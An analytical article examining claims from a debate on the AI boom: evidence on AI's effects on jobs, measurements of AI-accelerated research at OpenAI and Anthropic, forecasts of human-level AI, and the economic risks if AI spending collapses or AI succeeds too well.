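Patel thought AI had taken few jobs because automating a job involves far more than people had assumed. A bookkeeper, for example, might spend three days a week entering invoices and the other two chasing missing receipts, noticing that a supplier has billed twice and remembering which customers always pay late. If AI takes over the invoices, a small business still needs its bookkeeper. A company with ten bookkeepers could manage with four, but only by reorganizing the work, and it may prefer to wait until some of them leave. Much of what a good bookkeeper knows comes from months on the job, a kind of learning Patel thinks current models lack.

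Clark added that models fail in odd ways. He said they had scored as "superhuman" on supposedly hard tests but could not correct their own mistakes, though this was improving. Patel wondered whether people are just as uneven, but in different ways. In the models' favor, McKenzie cited one that could translate a news article into Japanese about as well as a professional, even though its makers had tried to train it only on English text.

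Patel may be right about people, but employers have had a long time to get used to human mistakes. They know that a tired clerk swaps digits, so they have someone check the totals. They don't yet know where a model will go wrong, so they have to check everything or accept errors they can't predict.

### Work that a computer can check

Clark thought coding came first because it is relatively "closed loop". A model writes code, a computer runs it, and everyone can see whether it works.

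If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. If a computer can test the result, the model can try again whenever it fails, and three independent attempts raise the chance of success to about 94%. A legal memo has no such test, so somebody has to read the whole thing to check for mistakes, and a careful reading can take nearly as long as writing the memo.

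Clark expected other office workers to follow the coders, in a "diffuse but broad way", across scientific research, law, academia and consulting, because models could now search the web and connect to other software through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In his own research on how the costs of space launches and solar power fall over time, he no longer had to move information back and forth between the model and everything else.

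These tools remove a lot of tedious work, but they let a model check only part of what it produces. A model with web search can find the price of a solar panel in 2015, but it can't test whether a report's conclusion is sound the way it can test code by running it.

Use of AI spread during 2026. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, more than 40% of employed Americans used AI at work, most commonly in sales and marketing, IT, strategy, finance and accounting. But by the Census Bureau's count only about 20% of firms used it, and most of those used it narrowly. Clark was right that AI use would spread, but he didn't say how many jobs would go. What had "happened to coders" by January was that they used AI heavily, without mass unemployment.

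### Tutors, plumbers and electricians

Patel compared his preference for AI tutors over human ones to people paying extra for a driverless Waymo instead of an Uber. He concluded that for many jobs, customers might pay more to avoid a human. Burry doubted that the trades were as safe from AI as people say, because he could photograph a problem at home and have Claude explain the repair.

In both cases a customer does without a professional, and no employer replaces anyone. Job losses of this kind are hard to see because a tutor with three fewer students hasn't been laid off, and the government's monthly payroll count leaves out the self-employed.

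Neither example applies very widely, though. Patel is a motivated adult preparing for interviews, while parents who hire a tutor for a reluctant teenager are partly paying for someone to make the teenager work. Burry lacked only the knowledge for his repairs, which also require tools, some skill with his hands and, for much electrical work, a permit.

### Burry's two historical claims

Burry wrote that the Industrial Revolution and the "Services Revolution" had affected labor so strongly that governments introduced and later extended compulsory schooling to keep young people out of the workforce for longer. He saw no similar effect from AI.

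The history only partly supports him. Prussia ordered children to attend school in 1763, before it had much industry. England began industrializing in the late 18th century but did not make schooling compulsory nationwide until 1880, and in the meantime its factories hired children in large numbers. American states passed compulsory schooling laws between 1852 and 1918, mostly because reformers wanted literate citizens and wanted children out of the mills.

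The motive Burry described did exist. Trade unions supported compulsory schooling and child labor laws partly because children worked for less, and during the Depression of the 1930s politicians openly wanted teenagers to give up their jobs to adults. But the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz estimated that these laws explain at most about 5% of the rise in American high school enrollment between 1910 and 1939. Governments also took decades to respond to industrialization, so the lack of a response to AI three years after ChatGPT is weak evidence that AI matters less than industrialization did.

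He also claimed that Microsoft added 18,000 employees from 2000 while its stock "went nowhere for 14 years". Microsoft grew from about 39,000 employees in mid-2000 to 57,000 in mid-2004, so his number fits the first four years. It had 99,000 by mid-2013 and 128,000 a year later, after buying Nokia's phone business. He is right about the stock, which at the end of 2013 was still well below its December 1999 peak.

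Burry used Microsoft to argue that investors can learn nothing about value creation from a company's number of employees. The correct figures support this argument better than the ones he used, because Microsoft more than tripled its staff while its share price stayed flat. But its profit also more than doubled, so it did create value, and the share price didn't rise mainly because investors had paid far too much in 1999.

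### How many engineers in 2035?

Burry gave these figures in answer to a question from McKenzie, who said that Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft employed on the order of 500,000 engineers. That number is rough because the companies don't publish comparable counts. McKenzie asked the others to forecast the number for 2035 or explain why headcount was the wrong measure.

Burry said this number was the wrong thing to measure, but loosely forecast that it would be "lower, or not much higher", because he expected a very long downturn. He didn't mention automation. He noted that the hyperscalers had laid people off when their shares fell in 2022 and hired most of them back when the shares recovered. Clark didn't answer, and Patel only asked about Burry's preferred measure, return on invested capital.

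Either Burry's downturn or successful coding agents could therefore cause a fall to 400,000 engineers. If the companies kept releasing more software with fewer engineers, automation would be the more likely cause.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known sign that AI was affecting employment was already public when the debate came out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers had stayed stable.

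The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other businesses. Their sample follows the same firms over time and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how far a language model could do each of an occupation's tasks. The 16% figure allows for shocks to individual firms, so a struggling employer's cuts don't count as an effect of AI.

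The August 2026 update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses a simpler calculation and puts the gap at 19%. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace. The new method gives a gap of 15% for July 2025, and the earlier figure of 16% isn't directly comparable because it was calculated differently.

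Several details fit an effect of AI:

- Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. They didn't dismiss more of them.
- The declines were in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.
- The gap remained after the economists removed technology firms and computer occupations, so it isn't only about programmers.

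The last of these is the best support for Clark's forecast, although customer service, where employment among the young is also falling, is not much like law or academia.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also discuss good reasons for doubt. In one version of the analysis, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree cuts this to 9 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Jobs for graduates may have been declining for some other reason. Or AI may be affecting graduates' jobs in particular, since models are good at what textbooks teach. But the economists found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which counts against the first explanation.

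### Did the decline start too early?

Another objection concerns timing. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations were already falling that year. They think higher interest rates explain this better than AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that they also found postings for junior and senior jobs in those occupations had fallen roughly in parallel. If AI were replacing beginners in particular, junior postings should have fallen more than senior ones.

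Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect hiring in general but poorly explain a decline concentrated among beginners. Their August data strengthen this argument, because the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

AI could well have caused some of the later fall in hiring, though not the part that began before most employers had heard of it. SIEPR points out that when the Stanford economists added more controls, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024, by which time models were much better and more companies used them.

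### Studies that find little effect

Most research on the whole workforce finds that AI has had almost no effect on jobs. In the government's household survey, unemployment among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI rose by 0.77 percentage points between 2022 and 2026, slightly less than the 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. A large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records found that AI had changed how people spent their time, but not their employment, hours or pay.

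Employers give similar answers. In the Census Bureau's survey, 5% of firms reported that AI had affected employment, split evenly between gains and losses. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey, 80% of executives said AI hadn't yet changed their headcount or productivity. Another study found that firms grew their staff by 10% in the two years after adopting AI, though expanding firms may be more likely to adopt it.

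These results don't rule out a real problem for young workers. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed jobs in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, fewer than 60,000 jobs would be missing from a sample of up to 5 million people, or about 1%. The household survey is too small to measure such a narrow group reliably. Patel's phrase "spreadsheet microscopes" fairly describes what it takes to find the effect.

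The effect is easier to see among recent college graduates. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. AI is one of several possible causes, along with the general slowdown in hiring.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. The totals here come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the AI figures from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *AI layoffs surge 16-fold in November* (2026):

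| Period | Announced job cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Job cuts attributed to AI were 160% higher in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Revell (2026) reported in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* that AI had been the most common reason for cuts for three months in a row in the spring.

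A figure that can rise sixteenfold in a month depends heavily on a few large announcements. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030. Such a plan is counted at once, although the jobs will disappear over several years and factory automation may owe little to language models. Still, Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI, "not just technology companies" (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

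Employers also have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. According to Brookings, blaming AI makes a chief executive look better than admitting to hiring too many people after the pandemic. Some companies may be cutting staff to free up cash for AI, in which case people lose their jobs without AI doing their work. But the count misses jobs that companies decide not to fill, which is where the Stanford economists found the effect.

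Total announced cuts fell 41% from the first eleven months of 2025. More than half of that drop came from government, which had made very large cuts the year before. Even taken at face value, the cuts attributed to AI come to about 13,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off more than 1.5 million people a month.

### Unemployment, and Burry's test

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The government also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, as PBS News reported in *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%.

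The unemployment rate fell because the labor force shrank by 178,000. People who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the low rate may leave out some discouraged workers. But the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that employers had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over three months, which is enough to keep unemployment steady when net immigration is close to zero. The November losses were also mostly outside the industries where AI would be expected to cut jobs. Government and transportation lost the most jobs, while financial firms, which use AI heavily, lost only 5,000.

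Burry had said he would recalibrate if autonomous AI agents displaced millions of jobs at the biggest companies. They haven't done so. Since Challenger began counting in 2023, employers of every size have attributed 214,218 announced job cuts to AI, and few if any of the announcements would show that an autonomous agent had taken over the work. If two million people had lost their jobs to AI and were still looking for new ones, the unemployment rate would be more than a percentage point higher.

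His test is very hard to meet. The five companies in McKenzie's question could dismiss all 500,000 of their engineers and still be well short of one million. The test also requires displacement, while the best evidence so far is of young people whom companies never hired. AI could therefore do a great deal of damage to careers without meeting the test.

Burry added that even millions of lost jobs "would not necessarily help me understand where the durable advantage is". As with Buffett's escalator, customers might get all the savings, and the AI companies might not earn much either. One million jobs at $80,000 a year cost employers $80 billion a year. If agents did the same work for a fifth of that, AI companies would take in $16 billion. At that rate, AI would have to replace about 31 million workers to reach the $500 billion of revenue in Burry's other test, unless most of the revenue came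 from people who use AI and keep their jobs.

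## What if AI begins to improve itself?

The revenue calculations so far assume that AI keeps improving at roughly its present pace. Patel's main reply to Burry was that the pace is what matters. He wrote that if a B200, an Nvidia chip, could run the most productive human minds, then the world is "massively underinvesting".

In January 2026, Patel forecast that AGI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, between 2031 and 2041. A chip installed at the end of 2026 will be three years old at the end of 2029 and six at the end of 2032, so most of his range comes too late for the people buying chips now. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI with little or no human work, could make AGI arrive years earlier. It could also make existing chips more valuable, because a better model can often run on an old chip.

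Even then, investors might not get rich, because competition between chip owners could hold rents down and pass most of the gain to customers.

### The slowest step

Clark wrote that all the leading labs were using AI to speed up their own research, but that a lab is "only as fast as the weakest link in the chain". His example was a lab that writes code ten times faster but reviews it only twice as fast.

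Suppose a change to a training program takes ten hours, five to write the code and five to review it. With Clark's speed-ups, writing takes half an hour and review takes two and a half hours. The change now takes three hours, so the work goes about 3.3 times as fast. Review takes up five-sixths of that time, so even instant writing would raise the speed-up only to 4 times.

This assumes that the same people can switch between writing and reviewing. If a separate team does the reviewing and is already busy, the lab can finish changes only as fast as that team can review them, which is twice as fast as before.

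Coding is also only part of research. Suppose writing and reviewing code take four of every ten hours, and choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results take the other six. The same two speed-ups would then cut the total from 10 hours to 7.2, making research about 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly argues that the steps that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and that computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

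If AI could do every step of AI research, human working speed would no longer limit progress, and each improvement would speed up the next. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop and makes research 50% faster. The next generation takes 8 months, the one after that a little over 5, and the total stays under three years no matter how many generations follow. This is a simplification, because experiments take time even for a very capable researcher. Improvements also get harder to find. If each generation requires 50% more work than the last, the two effects cancel out and every generation takes 12 months.

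Clark considered it an open question whether a lab could build an AI that improves itself. In January he was almost certain that none existed, but he saw "extremely early signs" of models doing parts of the research. They could write kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations, and could retrain freely available models for new tasks without help.

### What the labs measured in 2026

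In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI published a second set of measurements in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without human help:

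| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, so better models don't necessarily explain the whole improvement. An AI intern that finishes a day's work unaided about one time in three needs a lot of direction. Between January and July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

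Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also criticized the agents' judgment. They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the researchers discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

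The median OpenAI researcher's use of AI, at list prices, rose from a little over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day by October. That comes to $600,000 a year over 250 working days. This use creates demand for chips long before any customer pays for the resulting model, so a lab that automates its research may need more money from investors at first.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If six people with agents do the work of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

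Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% by August, The Rundown AI reports. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead.

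### How METR got its estimate for Anthropic

METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The main public evidence for this is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

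Other ways of analyzing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic was also running out of benchmarks that were difficult for its best models.

METR was confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train models. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

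But AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life". So AI still depended on people to improve itself in the autumn of 2026, but it was doing much more of the work than when Clark wrote.

METR's result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% during the year.

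Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that individual researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) She reasons as follows:

1. A model's ability depends on how much computing goes into its training and how efficiently the training uses it. If the computing grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
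2. Finding ways to improve efficiency takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work, so researchers have to get 4 to 9 times as much done.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises the speed-up they need to about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. That isn't strong confirmation, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also warns that people may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

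Cotra's answer depends heavily on the second step. If efficiency is improving 2.5 times as fast, and researchers' work and experiments matter equally, the work has to speed up about 6 times. The required speedup is under 4 times if the work counts for 70% and experiments for 30%, and over 20 times if those weights are reversed. Nobody outside the labs knows the right weights, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

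### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automated research is a plausible cause.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold.

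Early in November Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's report, Cotra thinks it already had. The policy requires only that automated research be a plausible cause of the doubling, not the sole cause, and METR thought AI was responsible for most of it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time and had a reason to sound optimistic about its technology, though in August it had erred on the side of caution.

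### Can models have the ideas?

At OpenAI, at least, people seem to have supplied most of the ideas so far. OpenAI says that by August its researchers were using agents for more kinds of work than in January, but that high-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

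This is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research without having good ideas. Suppose a lab's researchers have a hundred promising ideas and enough time to test ten a year. If agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, the researchers might be able to test twenty a year, and the ideas would last five years instead of ten. Thinking of good ideas would eventually become the slowest step, unless models could do that too. The credit that OpenAI's researchers gave to Codex suggests that models were already making some contribution to new ideas.

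### Continual learning

In January Patel thought that models still lacked a central part of human learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. AI researchers call this continual learning.

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, and normally stop changing them before releasing it. During a conversation, the model can use anything in its context, the text it is currently working with, but its parameters don't change. If an accountant tells it on Monday how the company records refunds, it can use that information on Friday only if a person or some software puts it back into the context. A new employee would remember, and after six months would probably guess correctly how to handle a case nobody had explained.

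Companies can have a model keep notes, but this is only a partial solution because the model has to decide what to write down, and much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to put into words. Companies could also keep training the model on its own work, but training on new material can damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Maintaining a separate model for every customer is also expensive.

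Patel would call the problem solved only when using a model was like working with a skilled employee six months into the job, rather than one in the first hour. He didn't want to count anything as weak as the ability of GPT-3, released in 2020, to pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt. No lab seems to have publicly demonstrated a model that meets his standard by early December 2026.

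An AI lab may need continual learning less than an accounting firm does, since it trains new models all the time and can include records of its own research in the training data. So models could become very good at AI research while still being unable to retain what they learn when doing bookkeeping. They might then help people solve continual learning, which would give the rest of the economy the kind of AI Patel was waiting for.

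### Forecasts of human-level AI

Patel wrote in January that his range of dates for AGI had narrowed a lot since 2020. Models had kept improving as they got bigger, so he no longer gave much weight to the possibility that the field was on the wrong track and AGI would not arrive until the end of the century. He said he would change his forecast if progress was significantly faster or slower than the trend. A doubling of the pace would qualify, if METR is right and the doubling also holds for less well-defined work.

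Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, but AI research only partly consists of such tasks. Researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model's scores, but doing so can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. Further acceleration therefore depends on models developing good judgment about which experiments to run, and OpenAI's researchers were still complaining about the models' judgment in the autumn.

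Simple extrapolations give much earlier dates than Patel's. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and projected that the company's research would be nearly fully automated by the end of 2027. Extrapolations like Todd's assume that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first. Clark's chain suggests they are harder, because the work left for people at the end is whatever AI does worst.

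Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were far more cautious, giving a 14% chance to the scenario in which AI outperforms all software engineers by 2030.

| Forecast or target | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, January 2026 | AGI | 2031–2041 |
| Cotra's naive extrapolation | Superintelligence | By November 2027 |
| Todd's extrapolation | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 |
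| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |

A chip installed at the end of 2026 would be only 15 months old at OpenAI's target date, so its owner could benefit even if the chip lasted just three years, as Burry believes. By the earliest date in Patel's range, a three-year chip would already be retired, and a six-year chip would have about two years left. To bring in revenue during the chip's remaining life, an automated researcher would still have to produce models that customers would pay more for.

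### Clark's two surprises

McKenzie had asked what 2026 headline would make each of them reconsider. Clark named two.

One was a breakthrough in training models across many separate sites, along with a group assembling enough computers to use it. People could then build a leading model without relying on a giant company. The main obstacle is that chips training a model together have to keep combining their updates to it, which is easy inside one data center but slow over the internet.

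Sending a model with 100 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, from one site to another takes about 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each training step takes ten seconds, combining results after every step is impractical. If each site instead works alone for 500 steps, it computes for 83 minutes between exchanges and spends only about a quarter of its time communicating. The difficulty is getting the sites to learn as well separately as they would together, and finding enough of them. No group training this way seems to have matched the leading labs by December 2026. A success would have supported Burry's view that nobody has a durable advantage.

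Clark would also be surprised if scaling hit a wall, meaning that models stopped improving much as labs added data and computing power. No general halt has occurred, and METR estimates that progress at Anthropic sped up. But METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If better methods account for more of the progress, the returns from scale could weaken without anyone outside the labs noticing.

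That possibility matters to whoever is paying for the data centers, because a lab that gets more out of each chip might buy fewer chips. Some evidence suggests the lab would find more uses for them instead. In August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its Astra models, and the computing used for training and experiments on those models fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing.

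## Would the wider economy survive if the boom ended?

Substack put a version of this question in the debate's title, but the participants hardly discussed it. Burry predicted "a very long downturn" but didn't explain how it would spread to the rest of the economy.

The economy could suffer if AI earns too little, because investment would collapse and share prices would fall. It could also suffer if AI works so well that employers no longer need millions of workers, who would then have less to spend. Burry's arguments in the debate are mostly about the first risk, but in February 2026 he shared an essay about the second.

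### Do shares peak halfway through a boom?

Burry wrote in the debate that in past booms stocks "peaked about halfway through", and companies spent the rest of the money while investors grew steadily gloomier. He thought AI had already reached that point in January 2026. Two of the best-known investment booms only partly fit the rule:

| | British railways | American telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| Boom begins | 1843 | 1996 |
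| Shares peak | August 1845 | March 2000 |
| Spending peaks | 1847 | 2000 |
| Fall in shares | About two-thirds by 1850 | 78% by October 2002 (Nasdaq index) |

British railway shares roughly doubled in two and a half years, then began to fall before companies had built most of the lines. Construction spending peaked two years later at about £44 million, or roughly 7% of national income. Building continued partly because investors had paid only a deposit on many of their shares and legally owed the rest in installments. Alphabet's $1.08 trillion of commitments could similarly keep the AI boom going.

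In the telecom boom, shares and spending peaked in the same year. By then companies had laid most of the cable, and their spending roughly halved by 2003. Railway shares peaked well before the halfway point of construction and telecom shares well after it, but both peaked before construction ended.

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and Nvidia both reached records on October 6, 2026, so AI shares did not peak in January. If October 6 was the peak, Burry was nine months early. By then the four biggest spenders had spent about $1.2 trillion since the start of 2024, so his rule would imply another $1.2 trillion to come. If spending matches Fitzgerald's forecast, they would spend that by the end of 2027.

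### If the spending stopped

Investment adds less to an economy when it pays for imports. Suppose an American company buys $100 of equipment for a data center and $70 of it comes from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $70, so American GDP rises by only $30.

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth differ widely for this reason. In 2025 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of that year. But that figure wasn't adjusted for imports, and much of the software had nothing to do with AI. Furman's 2026 estimate of 0.3% of GDP is adjusted for imports.

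The four hyperscalers' accounts show that they spent $96 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, or about $380 billion at an annual rate. That increase equals 1.2% of GDP. The dollar value of American business output was growing about 7% a year, so as a rough estimate, AI spending made up a sixth of growth before subtracting imports. If two-thirds of the money went abroad, the share was about a twentieth.

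Growth depends on how much investment increases, so the economy would lose this contribution as soon as spending leveled off. If the four companies halved their $730 billion of spending within a year, the direct loss would be about 1.2% of GDP before subtracting imports and 0.4% after. Construction workers and equipment makers would suffer, but much of the loss would fall on Taiwan and South Korea.

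### If share prices collapsed

A stock market crash would probably do more damage. Economists commonly estimate that people spend 2 to 5 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, former second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households about $20 trillion. At 3 cents per dollar, they would spend $600 billion less each year, which is nearly 2% of GDP and more than four times the loss from halving data center spending.

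The richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of all household-owned stock. They can draw on savings, so they might cut their spending by less than the usual estimates suggest. But they account for a very large part of the country's spending, so the economy would weaken noticeably if they became cautious.

In January 2026, the IMF considered a milder case, in which AI shares fell moderately and credit tightened. It estimated that this would lower world growth by about 0.4 percentage points from its forecast of 3.3%, so the world economy would still grow at close to 3%. However, the IMF made this estimate before the hyperscalers raised their spending plans and used up most of their free cash flow.

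The dot-com crash is a fairly reassuring precedent for the wider economy. The American recession of 2001 lasted eight months, and unemployment rose from about 4% to a peak of 6.3% in 2003. But the Nasdaq didn't return to its March 2000 level until 2015. The stock market could therefore go through Burry's "very long downturn" without the wider economy doing the same.

The government also helped in 2001, when the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. In December 2026 investors expected it to raise rates, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The Fed would have room to cut rates if the boom ended, but it might hesitate if inflation was still high. An AI bust would make cutting easier by lowering the price of memory chips and other things that data centers buy in bulk.

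### Could lenders spread the losses?

The 2008 mortgage crash hurt the economy far more than the dot-com crash because banks had borrowed heavily to hold mortgage debt. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $97 of borrowed money is insolvent once the loans lose more than 3% of their value, and its lenders may withdraw their money before that. A pension fund that buys $100 of bonds with its members' contributions could lose $20 and survive, because the members can't all demand their money at once.

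The danger from AI debt depends on who holds it and whether they borrowed to buy it. A 30% loss on $1 trillion of AI loans and bonds would be $300 billion, or about 1% of American GDP. Pension funds and insurers could absorb that loss if it were spread widely, but it could cause a crisis if it fell on a few institutions with little capital.

Private credit makes this hard to check. The funds usually limit how quickly investors can withdraw, which protects the funds from a run, but many also borrow from banks. In December 2025 the Bank of England warned that debt was paying for a growing share of AI infrastructure. It expected spending to exceed $5 trillion over five years. Hyperscalers would fund about half of that from their own cash, and most of the rest would be debt. The Bank concluded that a fall in AI shares could cause losses for lenders as well as shareholders.

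Burry predicted that short-lived chips would ruin private credit. Even if they did, he would still have to show that the losses would reach the banks. The telecom bust ruined many bondholders, including WorldCom's, without causing a banking crisis.

### If AI succeeds too well

The essay that Burry shared, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026), imagines the opposite danger, in which AI meets its backers' hopes and causes a depression by doing so. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah, an investor, wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

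The imagined crisis feeds on itself:

1. AI agents become good enough to replace many office workers. Companies lay people off, and their profits rise.
2. People who have lost well-paid jobs spend less, and so do people who fear they will be next.
3. Companies lose sales, so they cut costs by replacing more workers with AI.
4. Former professionals struggle to pay their mortgages, and software companies can't repay their loans, so lenders lose money too.

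In the essay's fictional scenario, unemployment reaches 10.2% by June 2028 and the S&P 500 falls 38% from a peak of about 8,000, according to the newsletter Baseline Crypto. The essay came out on a Sunday in February, and stocks fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

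Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, responded within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that the firm accused the essay's writers of ignoring basic macroeconomics. Citadel argued that new technology makes goods cheaper, which lets people buy more. It expected companies to adopt AI gradually, and thought that replacing workers on such a scale would need so much computing that its price would rise until people were cheaper than AI for many jobs.

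Citadel is right that income doesn't disappear when a machine replaces a worker. Suppose an employer replaces workers who cost $100 billion a year with AI that costs $20 billion. The workers lose $100 billion, the AI company gains $20 billion, and the employer's owners gain $80 billion unless competition makes the employer lower its prices.

Total spending can still fall, because the owners may spend less than the workers did. If the workers cut their spending by $90 billion, the AI company spends its $20 billion on chips, electricity and staff, and the owners spend $25 billion of their gains, demand drops by $45 billion. That is only 0.15% of American GDP, from the loss of a million jobs paying $100,000 a year. If ten million people lost such jobs, the drop would be 1.5%, enough to cause a recession if nobody responded.

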